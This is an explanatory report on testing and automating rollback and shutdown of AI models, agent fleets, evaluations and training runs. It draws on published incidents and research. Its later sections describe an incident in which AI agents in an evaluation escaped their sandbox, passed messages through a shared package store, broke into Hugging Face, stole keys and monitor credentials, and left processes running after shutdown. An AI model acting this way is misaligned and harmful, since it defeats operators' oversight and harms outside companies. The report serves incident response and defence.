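# Testing and automating rollback and shutdown procedures for AI systems

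## What it means to roll back or shut down an AI system

After releasing an AI model to the public, a company can roll it back, which means replacing it with an earlier version that is known to work. It can also shut the model down, which means ending every running copy and preventing new ones from starting. Software companies have done both with ordinary programs for decades. But AI models can write code, log in to other computers and work for hours with little supervision, so damage can spread while staff are still reading the first alert.

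### The parts of a running service

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. During training, the developer saves copies at intervals, called checkpoints, and one of them becomes the product. The model can answer requests only after a serving machine, a computer with specialised chips, loads the weights. Many copies of a popular model run at once, often in several data centres, some of which may belong to another company.

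A user's request first reaches a router, the software that picks which version of the model will answer. Developers use the router to shift traffic gradually from an old version to a new one, and can also use it to shift traffic back. The service then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally does not see. Safety classifiers, usually smaller models, check incoming requests and outgoing answers for forbidden content. A model that can take actions also has tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems. Engineers start, stop and configure all of this through the control plane, a separate set of management systems.

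A fault can be in any of these parts. A new system prompt can make a model behave badly even though the weights haven't changed, and restoring older weights won't fix that. An "earlier version" therefore has to mean the old weights together with the prompt, classifiers and tool settings that ran alongside them. Stopping every copy of the model also doesn't revoke its credentials. If an agent has copied a key to another machine, the key stays valid until someone revokes it.

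### What may have to stop

The most familiar case is withdrawing a public model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two early examples: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to build on it. The paper warns that companies will hesitate much longer once other firms' products depend on a model.

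A fleet of agents is harder to stop. An agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no approval of each step, and a developer may run hundreds of them at once. Agents leave behind things such as accounts, scripts and scheduled jobs, which can stay active after the agents stop.

Developers also run models that no customer sees. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, often before release and sometimes with safeguards switched off. A developer that stops one loses some test results and may have to delay a launch. An evaluation can still harm outsiders, as one did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A training run can occupy a large data centre for months, and engineers who stop it need a good checkpoint to resume from. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier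 AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October.

That last example was a pause, a temporary stop after which the same activity is expected to resume. A pause may keep the machines reserved and the work half finished, ready to continue. A shutdown has to leave nothing ready to continue, because software that manages large computing clusters commonly restarts any job that stops unexpectedly.

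### Smaller measures, and the idea of deployment corrections

Less drastic measures are often enough. The developer can close one account if a single customer is misusing a model, or take away a web browser if agents are misusing it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams first treated all these measures, from blocking an account to destroying a model, as one toolbox, and called them "deployment corrections". They based their list largely on an appendix about deployment controls in a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The table uses the categories from O'Brien, Ee and Williams and adds a last column showing what each measure leaves running.

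| Category | Examples | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block an account or a group; serve only an approved list of customers | The model, for everyone else |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications | The model, at lower volume |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs; shorten the text a model can take into account; withdraw customers' ability to retrain it; limit its autonomy | The model, with fewer abilities |
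| Use-case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses; cut off tools | The model, in the permitted uses |
| Shutdown | Withdraw it from the market; cut the power; destroy it; forbid re-release until an independent review | Possibly the developer's internal copies, if it only withdraws the model from the market |

The right choice depends on how the harm happens. A cap on volume slows a misinformation campaign, which needs thousands of outputs. It does little to stop someone from getting a pathogen design, because a single answer is enough, so a filter has to block that answer before the user receives it. Shutdown stops the widest range of harms but also breaks every application built on the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that in some industries this could itself cause deaths. They want developers and safety-critical customers to agree beforehand on a fallback, which might be an older model,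 ordinary software or human staff.

The paper uses "shutdown" more loosely than the strict sense. Withdrawing a model from the market ends public access, but the developer's staff and agents may still be running it. Cutting the power to one data centre stops the copies there but not those in another.

Rollback appears in an example of a threshold rather than in its own row of the list. If someone demonstrably uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer keeps the model available to an approved list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has a fix. The paper also allows for withdrawing earlier versions along with the current one, because it may be unclear whether they share the fault. None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall copies on other people's machines.

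### From the first alert to restored service

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In preparation, the developer sets thresholds, assigns authority and builds the tools. In monitoring, it looks for trouble and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it contains the harm and then repairs the cause, and in recovery it restores service and learns from what happened. O'Brien and colleagues adapted the scheme from a guide to computer-security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has since replaced that guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. In the new version, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) treat preparation as part of an organisation's everyday risk management and use "response" only for detecting, responding and recovering. Their reason is that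 incidents used to be rare and over in a day or two, but are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

Once an incident has begun, any rollback or shutdown goes through the same five steps:

1. Detect: a monitor, a customer or an employee notices that something is wrong.
2. Decide: a person, or a rule that someone wrote earlier, chooses what to stop.
3. Act: engineers or software switch the router, end the processes or revoke the credentials.
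4. Verify: someone checks that the copies have really stopped, or that the old version is really the one answering.
5. Restore: normal service returns, with the repaired model or a substitute.

The total time to safety is the sum of the first four:

time to safety = time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to verify

The sum includes verification because nobody knows whether the danger has passed until someone has checked. When a model runs in several companies' data centres, verification can be slow and depends on an accurate record of who hosts copies. The sum excludes restoration because a service can be safe while it is still unavailable.

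The formula shows where faster tools would help. Suppose detection takes 40 minutes, the decision 60, the action 5 and verification 15. A one-second off switch would cut only about five minutes from the two-hour total. Real delays can be far more uneven. CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June 2026, and that the company took the affected service offline only after it failed on 4 July. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

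*Deployment corrections* describes an invented incident that follows the same pattern over a few hours. At 1 a.m. one copy of a model starts hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power. About 15% of all answers have nothing to do with the question, and the share rises to about 30% within another hour. An automatic limit closes the service to most customers when 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go to software. If the limit counts all answers, it cannot trip until roughly 3 a.m., and only then if every person who sees a bad answer reports it. (This estimate is not from the paper, which does not say when the limit trips.) Analysts conclude by 5 a.m. that the cause is a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team lead on duty consults the playbook and orders an emergency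 shutdown alone. Approved customers, whom the automatic limit does not cut off, keep receiving corrupted answers until the shutdown.

### Recovery time and recovery point

Disaster-recovery planners use two standard measures for restoring systems. One is the recovery time objective, which *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines as the longest a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. It normally has to be shorter than the total outage the organisation will tolerate, because staff also need time to work through the backlog. In the guide's example, an office tolerates outages of 30 to 72 hours and allows 12 to 36 hours to restore its computers.

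A model's recovery time objective is the target time for getting a working model back to customers, even an older one. A developer might reasonably set a target of minutes for emergency services and a day for hobbyists. Short targets are expensive because, to roll back within minutes, a developer probably has to keep the previous version loaded on spare machines that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model.

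The recovery time objective concerns time without service, and meeting it can lengthen the time to safety, which measures how long the danger lasts. A team under pressure to restore service can meet the objective by restarting the faulty model. O'Brien and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested that service contracts make exceptions for such emergencies, so that developers do not re-release a dangerous model to meet an uptime guarantee.

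Swanson and colleagues define the recovery point objective as the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, given its most recent backup. The equivalent for a training run is a checkpoint. If engineers save one every six hours, a crash loses at most six hours of training. Bad behaviour may require going back further. If a model begins to pick up a harmful habit on Monday and the monitors detect it on Thursday, Wednesday's checkpoint already contains the habit. The team has to return to a checkpoint from before Monday, which it can do only if it kept one.

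The recovery point for a deployed model is the last complete combination of weights, prompt, classifiers and tool settings that worked. Customers' data complicates rolling back to it. For example, some customers will have trained their own variants of the newer model, and those variants may have no equivalent based on the older model.

### A plan on paper and a working capability

A developer can write all this down and still be unable to do it. The old weights may no longer load on the current serving software, or the only engineer with permission to switch the router may have left. The plan may be stored on a network that the team has just disconnected. Swanson and colleagues address older versions of these problems. They tell agencies to test backup tapes regularly, to check that the tapes can still be read, and to train recovery staff until they can work without the plan, which may be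 unavailable for the first few hours. They also distinguish discussing a scenario from testing the real equipment. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to decide, but checking whether the router responds to the command requires a test.

Outside assessments of AI developers' readiness are few and mostly critical. O'Brien and colleagues (2023) expected leading companies to have some of the necessary tools, but knew of no evidence that these would be enough in a catastrophe. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and urged developers to hold regular exercises. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety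 policies concentrate on prevention, and lists rollback and incident response among the measures that remain "ad hoc / underdeveloped".

However, published policies are weak evidence of what companies actually do. An operations team may practise rollbacks every week without mentioning it, and a company may promise a shutdown procedure that nobody has ever run. Reported fixes also need checking. The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, had not verified the company's fixes. A dated record of a real rollback, with the time each step took, would be much stronger evidence.

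The first question to ask any developer is whether it tests these procedures on the systems it would have to stop. The second is whether automating them removes the reliance on human operators. O'Brien and colleagues favoured automatic triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and manual ones for cases that no threshold covers. People still have to set the thresholds, notice failures the thresholds miss, and decide when it is safe to switch the model back on.

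## Returning a deployed model to an earlier version

Whether a developer can go back to an earlier model depends largely on what its engineers did before they released the new one. They need a complete older version that still loads, machines to run it on, and a release gradual enough that someone can spot a fault before the new model reaches every customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published an account of undoing a bad change, describing faults that lasted from 16 hours to about six weeks.

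### Keeping the old version ready

Engineers first store the complete old version, including its serving software, under a single label. They should occasionally load it on a real serving machine and send it test requests.

A developer that has moved its whole fleet to a new model has no machines still running the old one, so it has to convert them back in batches. Suppose it has spare machines equal to a tenth of the fleet, and that loading and checking the old version takes two hours. Engineers load the old version on the spare machines and send a tenth of the traffic there, which frees another tenth of the fleet for conversion. Ten rounds take 20 hours. If the developer had kept the old version loaded on enough spare machines to serve all traffic, the router could move every user back within minutes.

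During a gradual release, the old version is still serving most customers, so keeping it ready for a rollback takes few extra resources. Once the release is complete, the developer has to decide how long to keep the old version loaded.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the router sends a small share of traffic, perhaps 5%, to the new version and the rest to the old one. Engineers often call this small share a canary. Because both versions handle similar requests at the same time, staff can compare their error rates, complaints and classifier alerts without having to account for daily changes in traffic. If the new version does worse than a limit set in advance, the router sends all traffic to the old version.

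A hypothetical fault shows how much this can save. Say the fault causes 1,000 harmful replies an hour once every customer has the new model. Staff take 48 hours to detect it and 2 to decide, then move traffic back at a steady pace over 24 hours. During those 24 hours the harm falls in a straight line from 1,000 an hour to zero, so it averages 500:

1,000 × (48 + 2) + 500 × 24 = 62,000 harmful replies

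If the developer instead tries the model on 5% of traffic and stops the trial after four hours:

1,000 × 0.05 × 4 = 200 harmful replies

An instant rollback at full release would still leave 50,000 harmful replies. Limiting the trial to a small share of traffic reliably reduces that number twentyfold. The rest of the reduction depends on stopping the trial after four hours, which is much less certain. If the team took 50 hours to notice the problem and stop the trial, about 2,500 harmful replies would occur.

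Rare faults are also easy to miss in a small trial. If the service sends a million replies an hour and 1,000 of them are harmful, the fault affects one reply in a thousand. Even a reviewer who recognises every harmful reply has a 37% chance of finding none in a random sample of 1,000 from the new version, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The update had also been trained on users' thumbs-up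 and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks favoured agreeable answers. A trial that measured whether users liked the answers was therefore poorly suited to catching the problem.

### Switching back and checking every platform

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm. They started the full rollback on Monday 28 April, and it took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would follow later on 29 April.

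The prompt change was a sensible stopgap. In the hypothetical case above, a prompt that halved the harm just before the 24-hour rollback would prevent 6,000 harmful replies, but not the 50,000 already sent.

Once the router has moved the traffic, someone has to check that each region and each product is using the old version. This can take a long time, as Anthropic's experience shows. The company serves its Claude models directly and through Amazon and Google, on three families of chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults in the serving system in August and September of that year.

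| Fault | Went live | What Anthropic did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Deployed corrected routing on 4 September; finished by 16 September on its own platform and Google's, and by 18 September on Amazon's | 30 days to the first fix, up to 44 to the last platform |
| A wrong setting put stray characters, such as Thai script, into English answers | 25 August | Rolled the setting back on 2 September | 8 days |
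| New code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Rolled the code back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and at its peak, in one hour on 31 August, it affected 16%. A developer that counts only requests will underestimate how many people such a fault affects. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and the router tended to send their follow-up messages to the same server.

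Overlapping faults also make a rollback hard to verify, because complaints continue after engineers have fixed only one fault. Engineers therefore need a test that reproduces the particular fault. Anthropic's usual tests and its initial releases to small groups had missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would test quality continuously on the live service.

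Users need to know what changed and when, so that they can recheck work from the affected days. OpenAI did not announce its April update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and later called this a mistake. Anthropic named the affected models on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), as it identified them. But on 9 September, Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted notices from Anthropic that described the routing fault as resolved and as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. Anthropic later gave 16 and 18 September as the dates by which the fix had reached every platform. A developer should wait until a fix has reached every platform before telling customers that the fault is resolved.

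### What has to go back with the weights

Old weights can misbehave if the parts around them are still new:

- **Prompt.** A system prompt that corrects the new model's flattery may make the old model needlessly curt. OpenAI's Sunday-night patch is the kind of change that engineers have to remember to remove.
- **Classifiers.** A filter that engineers tuned on the new model's answers may block too much or too little of what the old one writes.
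- **Tool definitions.** These tell the model what each tool does and how to call it. If a tool has changed since the old model last ran, the model may call it in a form the tool no longer accepts.
- **Serving software.** Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe an error at Microsoft in which the code for customising models didn't match the code for running them. Engineers fixed it by returning users in certain regions to an earlier version of the running code.
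- **Caches.** Servers save intermediate calculations so that they don't have to reread a whole conversation for each reply. One model's weights produced those numbers, and another model can't use them.
- **Memory and history.** A conversation that began with the faulty model still contains its answers, and the old model will read them as context. OpenAI found that stored memories about a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

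Agents keep more state after a rollback than chatbots do. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback of an agent has to clear abandoned steps in the session history, unfinished writes to long-term memory, and cached state on the server. Otherwise the agent can reload steps that engineers meant to discard.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began repeating extremist views from users' posts and praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed this to a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that unexpectedly restored a set of discarded instructions. One told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, and another told it not to fear offending people.

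Staff noticed the problem the next morning. They ran experiments in which they removed instructions to find the lines responsible, and disabled the chatbot on X after the change had been live for 16 hours. They then deleted the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt. According to Dataconomy (2025), the account stayed frozen from Tuesday to Saturday, about four days, which was much longer than the change had been live.

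By xAI's account, the fault was in Grok's instructions, so restoring earlier weights would not have helped. It was the company's second such failure in two months. In May, xAI had blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's false claims about South Africa, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A prompt change can do as much damage as new weights, so it should go through the same staged release. Old prompts should be stored as part of a complete version, in an archive that the live service can't read.

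### How often rollback is the fix

Chen and colleagues examined severe incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers resolved 15.2% of them by rollback, restoring earlier code or software libraries in 8.9% of incidents and undoing a configuration change in 6.3%. Improvised, one-off fixes (22.4%) and recovery without help (19.7%) were more common. Engineers resolved only 7.6% with new code, which takes longer to write and test.

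The share looks low partly because many incidents don't come from a new release. Infrastructure problems such as worn-out chips and network failures caused 27.2% of incidents, and an older model would run into the same problems. Rollback suits faults that follow a change, and Chen and colleagues call it widely used and efficient for those faults.

The study gives the time taken by rollbacks and other fixes in normalised units, not hours, because Microsoft's policy kept real durations out of the paper. Generative-AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units to bring under control, compared with 0.65 for incidents in other cloud services, and they took longer with every type of fix, including rollback. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in other services. A fluent wrong answer produces no error code, so users are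 often the first to notice it.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform from April to June 2025, but has no separate category for rollback. Engineers ended 28% of the incidents with a manual change to code or settings, which may include some reversals, and took no action beyond monitoring in 48%. A quarter of incidents lasted more than about 32 hours from the start of the fault in April, and about 49 hours in May. Those times cover every kind of fix, so OpenAI's 24 hours is better evidence of how long a full model rollback takes, though it is only one case.

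### What a rollback can't undo

OpenAI's rollback did not take back the advice that GPT-4o had already given. When a model can take actions, a rollback also leaves their effects in place, such as sent emails, deleted files, and code that colleagues have merged into a product and built on. Engineers have to find and repair these separately.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its operator must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools into five classes.

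| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Read pending code changes | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Save a code change to a local project | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Create a database table | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or open-ended effort | Close a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | 39 |
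| Irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Overwrite records in a database | 115 |

More than half of the tools that change anything are in the last class, but the labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and 67 of the other 73 moved to a more serious class.

Their experiments also show that a technically perfect restoration can do harm. When an agent edited a file and someone else edited it afterwards, restoring the saved copy erased the later person's work in all eight tests. A method that merged the two histories kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, it stopped without changing the file. With shared code, the standard undo command removed a colleague's newer change and left the agent's mistake in place. An operator who restores a whole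 folder after an incident should first find out who has worked in it since.

Software for rewinding agents has improved, within narrow limits. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working folder together at each decision. If the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the software restores both and adds a summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, two OpenAI models succeeded more often with this system than when they carried on from the error or started again. But the agent itself chooses when to rewind, so the system is much less useful against a misbehaving agent than for one that has made an honest mistake. The software also can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) acknowledges that a similar system has the same limit and can't retract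 an email by restoring a checkpoint.

Rewinding an agent can repeat damage it has already done. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that restored agents repeated a completed action in all ten trials, and that none of 12 popular agent frameworks guaranteed this would not happen. The remedy is to keep a log of outside actions that the rewind does not erase. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews systems that record a compensating action for each outside change, such as a refund for a payment. These systems work only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

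Few agents keep the records needed for rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among agents with long-term memory, and finds that the ability to reverse outside effects is rarer still. If nobody recorded which stored fact led to which action, staff who later discover that the fact was false can't tell which actions to repair. Delaying an action is usually easier than reversing it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when the system held their outside actions in a queue for checking.

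### When the older version is unsafe or gone

Rolling back can restore a weakness that the newer model fixed. For example, the developer may have released the new model partly because users could trick the old one into giving dangerous instructions, and by the time of the rollback more people may know how to do it. The developer has to compare that risk with the harm of keeping the new model running. It might put its newer filters in front of the old model after testing the combination, or limit the old model to approved customers. It could also go back two versions, although an older model may have the same weakness.

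Sometimes it is better to roll back briefly and then deploy a new fix. Anthropic's earlier code for choosing words occasionally discarded the most likely word, and engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper compiler bug. Rolling back limited the damage, but the company still had to replace the faulty calculation with a slower, exact one.

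A retired version may no longer be available. The developer may have reassigned its machines to another model, its passwords may have expired, and its supporting software may be out of date. Chen and colleagues trace 12.7% of Microsoft's severe incidents to operating errors such as outdated software components and expired credentials. A version that has sat unused for months is likely to have both problems.

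The retirement date should therefore reflect how long faults stay hidden. OpenAI needed about two days to recognise the flattery, but Anthropic took 30 days to deploy its first fix for the routing fault. A developer that dismantles each old version after a week would have nothing to return to if a fault in new weights stayed hidden for longer. It would have to restrict the faulty model, repair it while customers use it, or shut it down.

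## Stopping and restarting agents, evaluations and training runs

A developer can roll back a chatbot because an older version can take over its work. No older version can take over from agents that are attacking another company, or from a training run in which a model is learning bad habits, so the developer has to stop the work, find everything it left behind, and later decide whether to restart it. OpenAI did all of this in the summer of 2026. After the alert that finally led it to act, it took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation, and another ten days to find the last known running copy from the family of models involved.

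### The order of work

A full shutdown has eight steps:

1. List every running copy of the model, with the machine it runs on, the job that started it and the credentials it holds. The list should include retrained variants and copies in other companies' data centres.
2. Block new launches. Engineers set the scheduler, the part of the control plane that assigns jobs to machines, to refuse any job that would load the model.
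3. End the running jobs. For a training run, engineers decide first whether to save a final checkpoint, which is useful as evidence but also preserves the faulty weights.
4. Revoke every password, key and token that the agents held or could have read. If they could have read a signing key, which a system uses to issue new credentials, replace that too.
5. Cut network access, including indirect routes through shared internal services.
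6. Remove the accounts, scripts and scheduled jobs that the agents left on other systems, after saving copies for the investigation.
7. Lock the weights. Engineers move them to restricted storage, delete the other copies and change the encryption keys.
8. Verify the result, preferably with records that nobody used to make the original list.

Responders block new launches before ending jobs because the scheduler may otherwise restart the jobs they end. Suppose 1,000 agents are running, responders end 100 a minute, and the scheduler replaces each one two minutes later. The number running falls to about 800 in the first two minutes, then stays there because the scheduler starts agents as fast as responders end them.

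Responders should usually end an agent's jobs before revoking its credentials, because an agent that is still running when its key fails can look for another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July attack on Hugging Face. As the agents lost access to systems, one wrote in its reasoning that it might make a new token, and another notified the others that a Hugging Face key no longer worked. Hugging Face had to revoke the keys anyway, because it couldn't end agents running on OpenAI's machines.

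The order can change in an emergency. If agents are attacking outsiders, cutting the network first may protect the victims before anyone has a complete list of agents. But it won't stop programs that the agents have already installed elsewhere. During the attack, agents put a script on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR also found that agents had set up automatic "trip-wires" to send information to other agents after their own runs had ended.

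### Why the list has to be complete

Every later step relies on the list. Responders won't end the job or revoke the credentials of a copy they don't know about, and a launch block that names one model may let a renamed variant through. If responders then check the shutdown against the original list, they will find that every listed copy has stopped and report success while the missing one keeps running.

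A large company's list of where copies of an AI system are running is likely to have small gaps. Suppose copies could be running in 30 places, including clusters, test systems and partners' data centres, and staff have a 98% chance of recording each place correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is correct is 0.98^30, or about 55%.

Engineers can reduce the risk of missing a running copy by building the list from several sources. The scheduler's records cover the jobs it started but may leave out processes that agents started themselves. Traffic records show busy copies but often miss idle ones. Logs of which machines have read the weight files can reveal both, unless someone has copied the files somewhere without logs. A machine that appears in one record but not another needs checking by hand.

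The list of agents' communication channels can also be incomplete. OpenAI estimated that one area of an internal server carried at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged on that server during the attack. METR found that the agents also used other areas of the server and passed some files through outside services, so closing the main channel would have left the others open.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or test. That suggests its responders had no such tool in July.

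### From the June alert to the July restart

The OpenAI incident began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package store that many of them shared.

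In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package store, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store.

A security monitor raised an alert about the research network the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 29 June, agents began running their own commands on the store. Stopping the evaluation on the day of the alert might have prevented this.

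The agents' heavy traffic brought the store down late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found unauthorised accounts and software. They took the store offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Over those two days engineers also removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the known weaknesses and restricted the kinds of request agents could make.

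OpenAI had paused some evaluations, and it approved a restart on 7 July. The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC that evening. Agents reached the internet again about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

The repairs dealt with known weaknesses in the server. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, which may have looked reassuring, but agents found another route within 36 hours. Rebuilding the store also erased the old messages but didn't change the model, which OpenAI had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. By the afternoon of 8 July, the model's agents were exchanging messages in a new way. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp its significance, when the company cleaned up the store. The restart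 therefore went ahead without a proper examination of why the agents had behaved as they did.

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which reached the company's live systems on 11 July. Most of these agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, while a small minority ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

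At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's AI-assisted analysis ranked as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know why. The attack slowed but continued for another day and a half, during which the remaining agents copied source code from Hugging Face and stole a signing key for OpenAI's own package store. Stopping most of a fleet, including the agents that direct the others, does not shut it down if the rest keep their credentials and network access.

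Hugging Face itself ended the attack by cutting off access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the last recorded action as 14:14 UTC on 13 July. OpenAI still didn't know that the agents were its own. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

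### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that finally led to a stop came on a Sunday at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 a.m. at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. It was for unusual use of internal accounts connected with the package store. The table is based on OpenAI's log.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitor raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets, including master keys for the package store and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
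| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that runs the package store |
| 16:35 | Agents start a job with special privileges; a second such job soon reads a copy of a machine's disk |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package store |
| 16:50 to 17:00 | Agents take over part of the live test environment, including connection points that other agents use |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the intended test task |
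| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs and disabling the test |

The agents also created connections that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to traffic from the internet. The stolen sensor credentials were a particular risk because an attacker who can interfere with a monitor may be able to hide from the people trying to stop the attack. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials.

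A stop soon after the alert would have prevented much of this. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would have required a pause by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Part of the damage on 19 July came from what the attack had left behind. Agents running a different unreleased model found the signing key that other agents had stolen six days earlier, along with code for using it, in a part of the package store that anyone on the system could read. They used the key to make themselves administrators again and could issue a new credential whenever they needed one, so revoking their credentials one at a time would not have kept them out.

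### Ten days to find the last copy

Responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing what the agents had made. They ended six jobs, disabled 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They did not delete the account that an agent had created at 16:48 on 19 July until 00:55, more than seven hours after the first stops.

Later that day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. From this, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. The link might have taken longer to find if responders had deleted the files without saving them.

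OpenAI also blocked all new ExploitGym launches on 20 July and removed the test from its list of available evaluations. It initially denied outbound network access to all jobs in the affected research environment, and later removed the package store from that environment altogether. Shutting down the models took longer:

- By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every workload using the family of research models had stopped, and it had locked the weights.
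- On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce answers) on the research model that had driven the attack, and on models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had found still running with little traffic.

OpenAI does not explain what remained to be stopped on 25 July, two days after it had reports that everything in the family was down. It also does not say why it missed the last checkpoint, though a copy that handles few requests is easy to miss in usage records. An inventory should record each model's ancestry so that responders can find derived models like these, which may share the original's behavior.

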